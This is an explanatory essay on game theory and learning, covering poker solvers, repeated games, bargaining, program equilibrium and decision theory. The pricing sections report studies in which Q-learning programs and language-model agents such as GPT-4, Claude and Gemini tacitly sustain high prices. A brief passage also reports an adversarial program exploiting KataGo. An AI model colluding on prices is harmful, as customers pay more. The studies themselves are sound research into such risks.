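If experience alone can lead players to equilibrium, computer programs should reach it before people do. A program can play millions of hands of poker against itself in a day and adjust after every one, while a tennis player may need hundreds of serves to detect one bad habit in a receiver.

### How poker programs approach equilibrium

Self-play means learning by playing against copies of oneself. For poker, the classic method is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. It keeps separate regrets for every decision a player might face. Situations that look the same to the player count as one decision, so two hands with the same private cards and the same betting share the same regrets.

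Suppose that at one such decision, the program would have earned 6 more in total by always calling, 2 more by always raising and 4 less by always folding. It ignores the negative regret and next time calls with probability 6/8 and raises with probability 2/8. The program weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that decision, leaving out its own choices, so it keeps learning about situations it currently avoids.

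A player's regret over the whole game can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at each decision, so the program only has to make the regret at each decision small. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are hard to exploit. The upper bound on exploitability halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

In 2015 the Alberta group used a version of this method to nearly solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average against its strategy. No-limit poker allows far more bet sizes and is too large to solve this way. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, solved a simplified version in advance and worked out the details during play. In 2017 it beat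 four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning about 0.15 big blinds per hand.

But a program can beat strong players and still be easy to exploit. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in most games by steering it into positions it misjudged. Amateurs could beat that opponent. KataGo's training method has no guarantee like the one for counterfactual regret minimisation.

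### More than two players

That guarantee no longer holds with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 each. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. If Ann follows the first equilibrium while Bob and Carol follow the second, she loses 2 every round, although all three are using equilibrium strategies. If she tosses a coin instead, she still loses an average of 1 per round when Bob and Carol always match each other.

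In a zero-sum game, a player facing one opponent can secure the value of the game by playing an equilibrium strategy. When there are two opponents, low regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibrium, and the player's result can depend on which pattern of play the others have settled into.

Programs can still win without the guarantee. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, which also learned by self-play, won about 0.05 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit poker against five professionals at a time. This is good evidence that the method works in poker, where players seldom gain by cooperating and the rules forbid collusion, but we can infer little from it about games where players do gain by cooperating.

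Commercial programs called solvers now compute near-equilibrium strategies for particular poker situations on an ordinary computer. Research since Libratus and Pluribus, such as *StratFormer*, looks for ways to win more from weak opponents than an equilibrium strategy would.

### What professionals learned from the software

Solvers became widely available around 2015, several years after the experiments in which poker professionals played simple card games badly. Many professionals now study with them and try to memorise simplified versions of their strategies, including how often to bluff. Most of the evidence that this has changed their play comes from the players' own accounts, from which we can't measure how much less exploitable they have become.

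Go has better records. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after such programs appeared, and players tried new moves more often. But both players in Go can see the whole board, so a professional can copy a good move without having to learn to randomise.

### Programs that set prices

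Two sellers, unlike two poker players, can both gain from high prices. Each has a reason to undercut the other if they compete only once. But when they compete repeatedly, high prices can be an equilibrium if each seller would respond to a price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the result that started the current debate. They had two programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run values. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of the two firms' last prices, so each table has 3,375 entries, one for each price a firm might charge after each combination. After charging a price, the program updates the entry for it:

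new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

The programs often chose prices at random at first, but did so less and less over time. Their profits ended up about 85 per cent of the way from the single-round equilibrium to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices rose again. Calvano and his co-authors interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

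Learning took about a million periods, which would be more than a century if prices changed every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reduced this to about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years, with a more modern method that also learns about nearby prices each time it tries one. Frick also cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others. Margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years where nearby competitors had all adopted pricing software, but didn't change significantly where only one station had.

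### Punishment or incomplete learning?

The programs have found an equilibrium of the repeated game if they deter each other from cutting prices, but not if they have only failed to discover that a cut would be profitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's market and then switched the learning off. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut, but several further tests suggest that the response isn't a punishment:

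- When they forced one program to raise its price, the other cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so it would have recovered from any disturbance.
- Programs from different pairs hardly cooperated when matched with each other. Prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the single-round equilibrium and the monopoly level.
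- Against an opponent programmed to keep prices high until someone undercut it, and then to punish for ever, 77 per cent of the programs undercut within four periods.

Undercutting for one period and then returning to the old policy was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano's interpretation requires. But the best possible plan against the partner's fixed policy would have raised a program's profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found that plan.

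*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) supports the other side. Its Q-learning program learned to punish a deviation for exactly one period. Frick found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations, and the gains were typically tiny in the rest. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one-period deviations too weak a test. Their own figure also has limits, since the average gain from the best plan was 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original study.

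High prices can arise without punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that they can come from simple programs that estimate demand with the wrong model and then choose the best price for that estimate. To see how this could happen, suppose two shops have no costs and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. In equilibrium, each charges 4 and earns 32. But if their prices happen to move together, each shop sees its sales fall by only 1 for every 1 it adds to its price. A shop that ignores its rival will conclude that the best price is 6, the monopoly price. If both charge 6, each earns 36. Either could earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5 while the other stayed at 6, but neither has data from a period when it cut its price alone.

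Better information about untried prices often brings prices down. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites a comparison in which Q-learning programs reached competitive prices when they learned what every price would have earned, but kept prices high when they learned only from the price they had charged. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods with one another in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Prices had reached the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings after ten million periods.

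The evidence suggests that incomplete learning explains most of the original Q-learning results, though more capable programs may learn real deterrence, and customers pay the higher price in both cases.

### Language models as price setters

In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put language models in Calvano's market and instructed them in writing to maximise long-run profit. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they chose GPT-4 based on how candidate models performed as monopolists. Two GPT-4 agents soon charged high prices without communicating, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices were. Newer models have produced similar results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion between agents running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,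 a small reasoning model, even though their price history began close to the equilibrium price.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested four newer models in a market with four firms, using each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. In the single-round equilibrium, the price is 1.33 and each firm earns 0.08. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20, but a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34.

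| Model used by all four firms | Share of the possible gain from monopoly pricing |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano gained nothing because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. This was a mistake, since even a cartel would earn more by charging less.

When different models shared a market, Gemini tended to open with the highest price and keep it high. Its rivals charged a few cents less, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's high price benefited its rivals more than itself, so a company choosing a pricing agent by its profits would have reason to switch to another model. Lee held each firm's model fixed, so the experiment can't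 show where such switching would lead.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between agents generally weaken tacit collusion, but that differences in model size can strengthen it, because the smaller model follows the larger one's lead. It also finds that an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the single-round equilibrium, almost to cost. These agents can therefore price above or below the equilibrium, depending on what their users tell them.

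How an agent receives information can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every period. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. When the researchers paired the two kinds of agent, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again, so prices never settled.

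### Inferring an opponent's strategy

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language-model agents can approach a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game without special training. The proof builds on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about rational learners, but here each agent best-responds to a single guess about the opponent's strategy, using a form of Thompson sampling.

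With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the loss from relying on one guess is at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. If an agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, so the loss approaches zero as the agent becomes certain.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The opponent's true strategy must be on the agent's finite list, and play must eventually rule out every other strategy on the list that would call for a different response. The agent must also carry out its chosen plan. The theorem does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors.

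Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a game about sales promotions. Under the first decision rule, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. Under the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own. Under the third, it picked a description of the opponent's strategy from a list, and the surrounding program simulated possible replies and chose the best. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and the table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched each target.

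| Decision rule | Any equilibrium action | A specified cooperative plan | The same plan, with payoffs to be learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% in four games, 0% in the fifth | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then simulate | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first target is easy to hit, since constant defection and constant cooperation both meet it in the prisoner's dilemma. For the second, the prompt described the cooperative plan and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it, so the agents didn't have to discover the plan or agree on it. Under the third rule, ordinary software also does the hardest calculation. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can be a useful part of a system that plays a repeated-game equilibrium, but not that the model finds one unaided.

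### Cooperation between Gemini agents

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with Gemini Pro. In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2. Each pays its bid and receives a proportional share. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9, but either could earn about 1.2 for one round by raising its bid to 0.35.

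When the prompt told the agents to consider only the current round, they converged on the equilibrium. A different prompt explained that everyone would gain from lower bids, advised the agents to signal cooperation by bidding low, and told them to punish an opponent who took advantage. With that prompt, they lowered their bids over ten rounds and approached the best joint result. With a prompt that only asked for the highest total over many rounds, agents tended to change their actions very slowly.

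Yao and colleagues also tested a game in which two firms choose how much to produce. The single-round equilibrium is 5 units each, and the best joint result is 3.75 each. In one run, both agents started at 5. One cut its output first, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. When the researchers made the opponent produce more, the agent did too, and it returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back. It produced more in the ninth round and played a best response in the tenth and last, when it had no future cooperation to protect.

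The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues measure play against the equilibrium of a single round, while Kang also counts cooperation as equilibrium play if the threat of future punishment could sustain it. Kang's games ended at random after round 200, so another round was always possible. The Gemini agents knew which round would be last, and backward induction from that round would have ruled out cooperation from the start. They instead cooperated until near the end, much as people do in the centipede game.

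### Reasoning or recall?

Language models are trained on many game theory textbooks, so a good answer in the prisoner's dilemma may be recalled from one. Altered games are a better test. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) used a market in which firms choose both their output and how much to invest in reducing their costs. The agents weren't told the equations and had to learn from results. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that always played it, and in all three against a firm that best-responded to the previous period. Recall can't easily explain these results, but trial and error could.

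When two GPT-4 agents played each other, they invested nearly the right amount but sometimes produced only half the equilibrium output. Average prices ranged from about 110 to more than 180 per cent of the equilibrium price. Investing well doesn't prove that the agents restricted output deliberately, though Deshpande and Jacobson argue that it does. Full investment was almost always best whatever the rival did, while the best output depended on the rival. The Q-learning programs also kept prices high, without any reasoning about why they should.

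Other changes expose weaker reasoning. In the output game, a firm's profit depends only on its own output and the total, so an agent that knows the total doesn't need to know the other firms' individual outputs. Yet Yao and colleagues found that when several Gemini agents played and saw only totals, cooperation broke down and play became somewhat erratic.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave four small, older models the payoffs of four standard games without their names. In one of them, called Harmony, action A is better for you whatever the other player does, and both players do best when both choose A:

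| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| You play A | 5 | 3 |
| You play B | 1 | 0 |

A player who understood this table would choose A every time. In 591 of 600 ten-round matches between copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, both players switched between A and B in every round. Granite 3.3 8B did the same in 498 of 600 matches. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B switched far less often across the four games.

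Letting the agents exchange one non-binding sentence before each round cut the average rate of switching from 64 to 19 per cent across all models and games. It also made joint play of A more common. Joint play of A is the equilibrium in Harmony, but in the prisoner's dilemma A means cooperating, which is strictly dominated in a single round. The messages made play steadier and more profitable, but brought it closer to equilibrium only in some games.

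Training can improve a model's play in a particular game. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. At their best, neither lost on average to a fixed set of hostile opponents. This result is weaker than a measure of exploitability, because a fixed set may not include the opponent that would win the most against the model.

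The models in these tests of reasoning are smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may do better. An agent that can write and run code could also compute a strategy instead of reasoning in words or recalling a textbook. In Kuhn poker, it could run counterfactual regret minimisation and play the result, which an opponent could exploit almost not at all. In a pricing game, the agent would still have to predict what the other agent will do.

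## If every player understood game theory, would their behaviour be settled?

Players who have mastered game theory still have to predict one another. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, asked members of the Game Theory Society to play the Traveler's Dilemma, whose only equilibrium is for both travellers to claim 2. Kaushik Basu, who invented the game, describes the results in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (Scientific American, 2007). Fifty-one members, nearly all professional game theorists, each submitted one strategy to play against all the others. Of the 45 who named a single number, three chose 2 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. Ten chose 100, which is never a best response.

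These players knew the theory, and they correctly expected high claims from their colleagues. Anyone who claimed 2 could earn at most 4 a game, while the player drawn at random to receive real money averaged 85.

The traveller's dilemma at least has only one equilibrium. When the same players meet again and again, there are usually a great many.

### The folk theorem

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another. Ann and Bob both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. If Ann keeps cooperating, she can expect a total of

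3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The first total is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. When δ is 0.9, Ann expects 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. When δ is 0.25, she expects 4 from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting. The same calculation applies if the game is certain to continue and δ is her discount factor.

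Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If Bob always defects, Ann loses 1 each time she cooperates and gains nothing later.

Equilibria can also be lopsided. Suppose δ is 0.9, and Ann and Bob both cooperate in odd rounds, but only Bob cooperates in even rounds. Ann averages 4 a round and Bob 1.5. Bob accepts this because any departure would lead to permanent defection, which would give him only 1 a round.

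The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone published it, applies to games that repeat without a known end. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player must get more than 1.

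One objection is that a punishment may hurt the punisher, who would then rather not carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the folk theorem still holds when players must always find it worthwhile to carry out their threats. The result covers every two-player game and, under an extra condition, larger ones. In the two-player proof, both players hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original plan. If either player refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again.

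When players know which round is the last, backward induction leads to defection throughout. But Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that in a long enough game, a very small doubt about the players' rationality can bring back nearly all the other outcomes. Which outcome appears depends on the kind of irrationality the players suspect.

### Experience, convention and focal points

The theory allows both steady cooperation and steady defection, so players have to get their expectations from somewhere else. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied how this happens among 266 students, who each played 23 to 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. A lone defector got 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The researchers varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round.

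| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | How likely your partner must be to use grim trigger before you should | Students who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | It never pays | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

The third column assumes that a partner who doesn't use grim trigger always defects. Cooperation is an equilibrium in every row except the first, yet it was common only where it made sense even for someone quite unsure that their partner would cooperate. In the 15 sessions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, it rose from the first game to the last in seven and fell in eight. Students were more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their previous partner had, so early luck could push a group towards cooperation or defection. Dal Bó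 and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and also found that a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough to produce high cooperation.

Outside the laboratory, players can rely on convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it, so a visitor who has studied game theory must still find out which side people use. People can follow a convention without explicitly agreeing on it, as in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same rhythm.

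Strangers with no shared convention may find a focal point, a solution that stands out to both of them. Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, and many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes a later test in which people had to name a year. Many named the year of their birth, but when they were paid for matching a stranger's answer, most named the current year, evidently because they had considered what would stand out to somebody else.

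Focal points are much less effective when players want different things. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that people often coordinated on an obvious label when both options paid everyone the same, but frequently failed when payoffs differed even very slightly between players. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that higher stakes helped only when payoffs were symmetric.

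The American Economic Association also describes a 2014 bargaining experiment by Andrea Isoni and others. Two players had 90 seconds to divide some discs worth money, and if both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither was paid. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one gave way just before time ran out. In one version, more of the value lay near the left-hand player. The layout did not affect the rules, but the left-hand players earned about 10 per cent more on average.

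### Agreeing on an improvement

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) distinguishes collective-action problems, where everyone wants the same improvement, from bargaining problems, where each side wants a different one.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example of the first kind. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and doesn't care about the other's streets. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans its own streets while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. The funds face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would sign a contract committing them both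 to give to global warming.

Ann and Bob's repeated game can become a bargaining problem. Both prefer cooperation to permanent defection, but Ann prefers the arrangement that gives her 4 and Bob 1.5, while Bob prefers the one that gives him 4 and Ann 1.5. If each refuses anything else, they defect forever and each get 1. Better ways of making binding agreements would help the two funds immediately, but would help Ann and Bob only if they could first settle on an arrangement.

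### Why able players can still fight

Fighting is wasteful, so there is always a deal that both sides would have preferred. DiGiovanni argues that capable players may still fight, because they have to choose before they know everything about each other.

One reason is private information. Suppose Ann and Bob dispute a prize worth 10, and a fight would reduce each one's payoff by 2. Ann is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance, and only she knows which. A fight is worth 6 to her if she is strong and 2 if she is weak, and she accepts any offer worth at least that much.

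Bob can offer Ann 6, which she will accept whether she is weak or strong, and keep 4. Or he can offer her 2. If she is weak, she accepts and he keeps 8. If she is strong, they fight, and he expects to gain nothing after costs. Suppose he thinks she is 70 per cent likely to be weak. The low offer is then worth 5.6 to him on average, so he makes it, and they fight three times in ten. When they do, a split of 7 for Ann and 3 for Bob would have been better for both.

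Bob's low offer was *ex ante* optimal, meaning it was best given his uncertainty at the time. If Ann turns out to be strong, the offer isn't *ex post* optimal, because a different one would have served him better. Ann can't convince him just by saying she is strong, because she would say the same if she were weak.

The other reason is commitment. A driver in Chicken who visibly commits to driving on can force the other to swerve, as long as the other hasn't committed already. Suppose that if neither driver commits, they obey the referee from the earlier example and average 5 each. The choice of whether to commit is then another game of Chicken:

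| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 5 each | You get 2, other gets 7 |
| You commit | You get 7, other gets 2 | 0 each |

Committing is better if the other driver is more than 50 per cent likely to wait. If each driver puts that chance at 60 per cent, each expects 4.2 from committing and 3.8 from waiting, so both commit, crash and get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits half the time. They crash one time in four and average 3.5, compared with 5 if neither could commit.

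A driver could avoid a crash by first finding out what the other has done, but if the other driver knows this, they have a reason to commit first. DiGiovanni calls such contests commitment races, though speed isn't essential to them. Some theorists propose that an agent needn't hurry, because it can later follow whatever policy it would have been wise to adopt earlier, ignoring anything it has since learned that would weaken its position. If both sides ignore each other's demands in this way, they are in effect choosing simultaneously again, however long they take.

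### Fair demands and graded refusal

A common proposal is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two players have 10 to divide and you consider 5 each fair. If the other player demands 8, you accept with a probability of 0.6. That player then expects 4.8, slightly less than the 5 from a fair demand, and so has no reason to demand 8. When you refuse, you lose the 2 you could have had, but you don't teach others to exploit you.

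DiGiovanni replies that this works only if the other side adjusts to your policy or has the same one. In our example, a player who expects to meet only graded refusers should demand 5. But if one opponent in ten would give in to any demand, demanding 8 yields an average of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.12, so it is the better choice. When that player meets you, there is a 40 per cent chance that both of you get nothing.

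One might hope that very able agents would all reason their way to the same fair policy. DiGiovanni gives several grounds for doubt:

- Agents may face high-stakes bargaining long before they are as able as they could be.
- Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different short cuts.
- The best way to bargain depends on whom you expect to meet. An agent whose past opponents usually gave in will have learned something different from one whose opponents usually fought.

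The third point matters most for the argument from competition, because success in past bargaining can make capable agents' behaviour diverge. DiGiovanni still expects them to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than a greedy one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler way to refuse. You first propose the outcome you consider fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side rejects it, you propose 98 for yourself and 99 for them, then 96 and 98, and so on, while they make similar concessions from their own starting point. The two series should meet at a deal that is a little wasteful but better than a fight, and neither side gains by starting with an inflated idea of fairness.

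But both sides have to take part, and DiGiovanni describes a player who wouldn't. She is confident that her opponent will back down rather than fight. If she joins the procedure, he no longer has to fear a fight and may ask for more, so she stays out. He could promise that her joining won't make him ask for more, but to check that promise, she would have to know what he would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

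### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs may be able to make commitments that people can't. Suppose the two charitable funds each let a program decide for them, and each program can read the other's code first. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple solution, which goes back to the 1980s. Each fund submits a program that gives to global warming if the other program is identical to it, and cleans streets otherwise. Neither fund can gain by submitting a different program, because the other fund's program would then clean streets. An equilibrium in the choice of programs is called a program equilibrium.

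This one is fragile, since an extra space in one program would end the cooperation. A sturdier program gives to global warming 1 per cent of the time without checking the other program, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain stops after about a hundred steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. If a fund submitted a program that always cleans streets, it would get 50,000 units 1 per cent of the time and 30,000 otherwise, an average of 30,200 instead of 40,000. Other designs cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will.

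These programs work well for collective action problems, but two programs that always clean streets are also in equilibrium, so each fund still needs to expect the other to use a cooperative program. Reading code also can't settle a bargaining problem by itself. If Ann's program accepts only the arrangement that gives her 4, and Bob's accepts only the one that gives him 4, each will read the other correctly and defect.

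### Does selection favour one theory of choice?

Able agents might still converge if selection favoured one way of making decisions. Much of this argument starts from Newcomb's problem. You may take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

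Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. The money is already in place, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, which always gets you $1,000 more than taking one. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you would expect if you learned that you had chosen it, and recommends taking one box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a program can face a similar choice when it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The copy will probably make the same choice as the program, even though the program's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

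DiGiovanni favours taking one box, but rejects the inference that selection should favour one-boxers because they end up richer. A causal reasoner who expects to meet the predictor can commit beforehand to taking one box, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill it. The causal reasoner gets the same million without giving up causal decision theory, and still behaves differently from one-boxers where no commitment could have influenced anyone.

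That reply doesn't help a causal reasoner who had no warning. If the predictor judges people who have never heard of the problem, those naturally inclined to take one box will leave richer. DiGiovanni thinks such problems rarely arise in life. Suppose a nervous job candidate would seem more confident if she resolved to be bold, and interviewers respond well to confidence. Her resolution would cause her to make a better impression, so a causal reasoner has good reason to make it.

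Evidence from learning programs is mixed. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by James Bell and others that, under certain assumptions, a common kind of reinforcement learning can settle only on taking both boxes. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite other learning methods whose behaviour is closer to what evidential decision theory recommends.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a forum post, argues that no decision-maker can do best against every opponent. It focuses on logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs. Suppose two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the amount they named, and otherwise both get nothing. An agent facing a rock with "9" painted on it does best to name 1, which leaves the rock with 9. No agent can average more than 5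 against its own copy, so the rock does better against this agent than the agent's copy does. An agent that refuses to give in to rocks does worse against the rock than something that always names 1.

Readers objected that the game is unfair. The agent gives in to a natural rock but would resist a person who had turned himself into one, so the payoff depends on how a player is made as well as on what it does. That is a reasonable defence of logical decision theory as an ideal, but selection favours higher payoffs whether or not the game is fair. If agents that give in shared a population with such rocks, the replicator dynamics would lead to 80 per cent rocks, and everyone would average 1.8 instead of the 5 they would average without rocks.

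### Does learning game theory make people less cooperative?

The political scientist Sonja Amadae argues that game theory does harm by presenting ruthless competition as the only rational choice. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, she thinks strategic calculation crowds out trust, and that once some people calculate, others feel they must too. Amadae remarks that her students in Finland, a high-trust country, simply cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that culture matters, but we would need to compare students before and after a course to learn how teaching game theory affects them.

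Studies of economics students come closer to that. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that economics graduate students put about 20 per cent of their money into a common fund, compared with about 49 per cent for other participants. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that economics students defected in about 60 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and other students in about 39 per cent. They also asked students at the start and end of a term what they would do in situations such as finding a lost envelope of cash. Honesty declined more in a class whose teacher specialised partly in game theory than in an astronomy class.

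Some of the gap exists before any teaching. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier examined voluntary donations by students at the University of Zurich in 2003. They found that economics students gave less because of who chose the subject, and found no sign that studying it made them less generous. Students' answers in a classroom also don't always match their behaviour. When Anthony Yezer and two colleagues left stamped envelopes containing cash in classrooms, students in economics classes returned more than half of them, while students in other classes returned fewer than a third.

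The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes nearly the opposite view to Amadae's in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). The argument is that groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so competition tends to produce kindness, honesty and anger at cheats. Millidge adds that this requires conditions such as repeated interactions, memory of who did what, and roughly equal power.

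Experiments support the claim about repeated dealings. From pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of one prisoner's dilemma. With about a 90 per cent chance of another round, cooperation rises from 62 per cent in people's first repeated game to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. With about a 10 per cent chance, it falls from 49 to 20 per cent. A course that covered only the one-round prisoner's dilemma would therefore leave out the conditions in which people become more cooperative with practice.

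A player who cooperates only out of self-interest will also look for occasions to gain more by defecting. Millidge suggests that people follow rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An agent that could work them out wouldn't need the rule, though it might calculate that stealing is never in its interest. In Ann and Bob's game, such an agent would cooperate while the chance of another round was 90 per cent and defect as soon as it learned that the chance had fallen below half.
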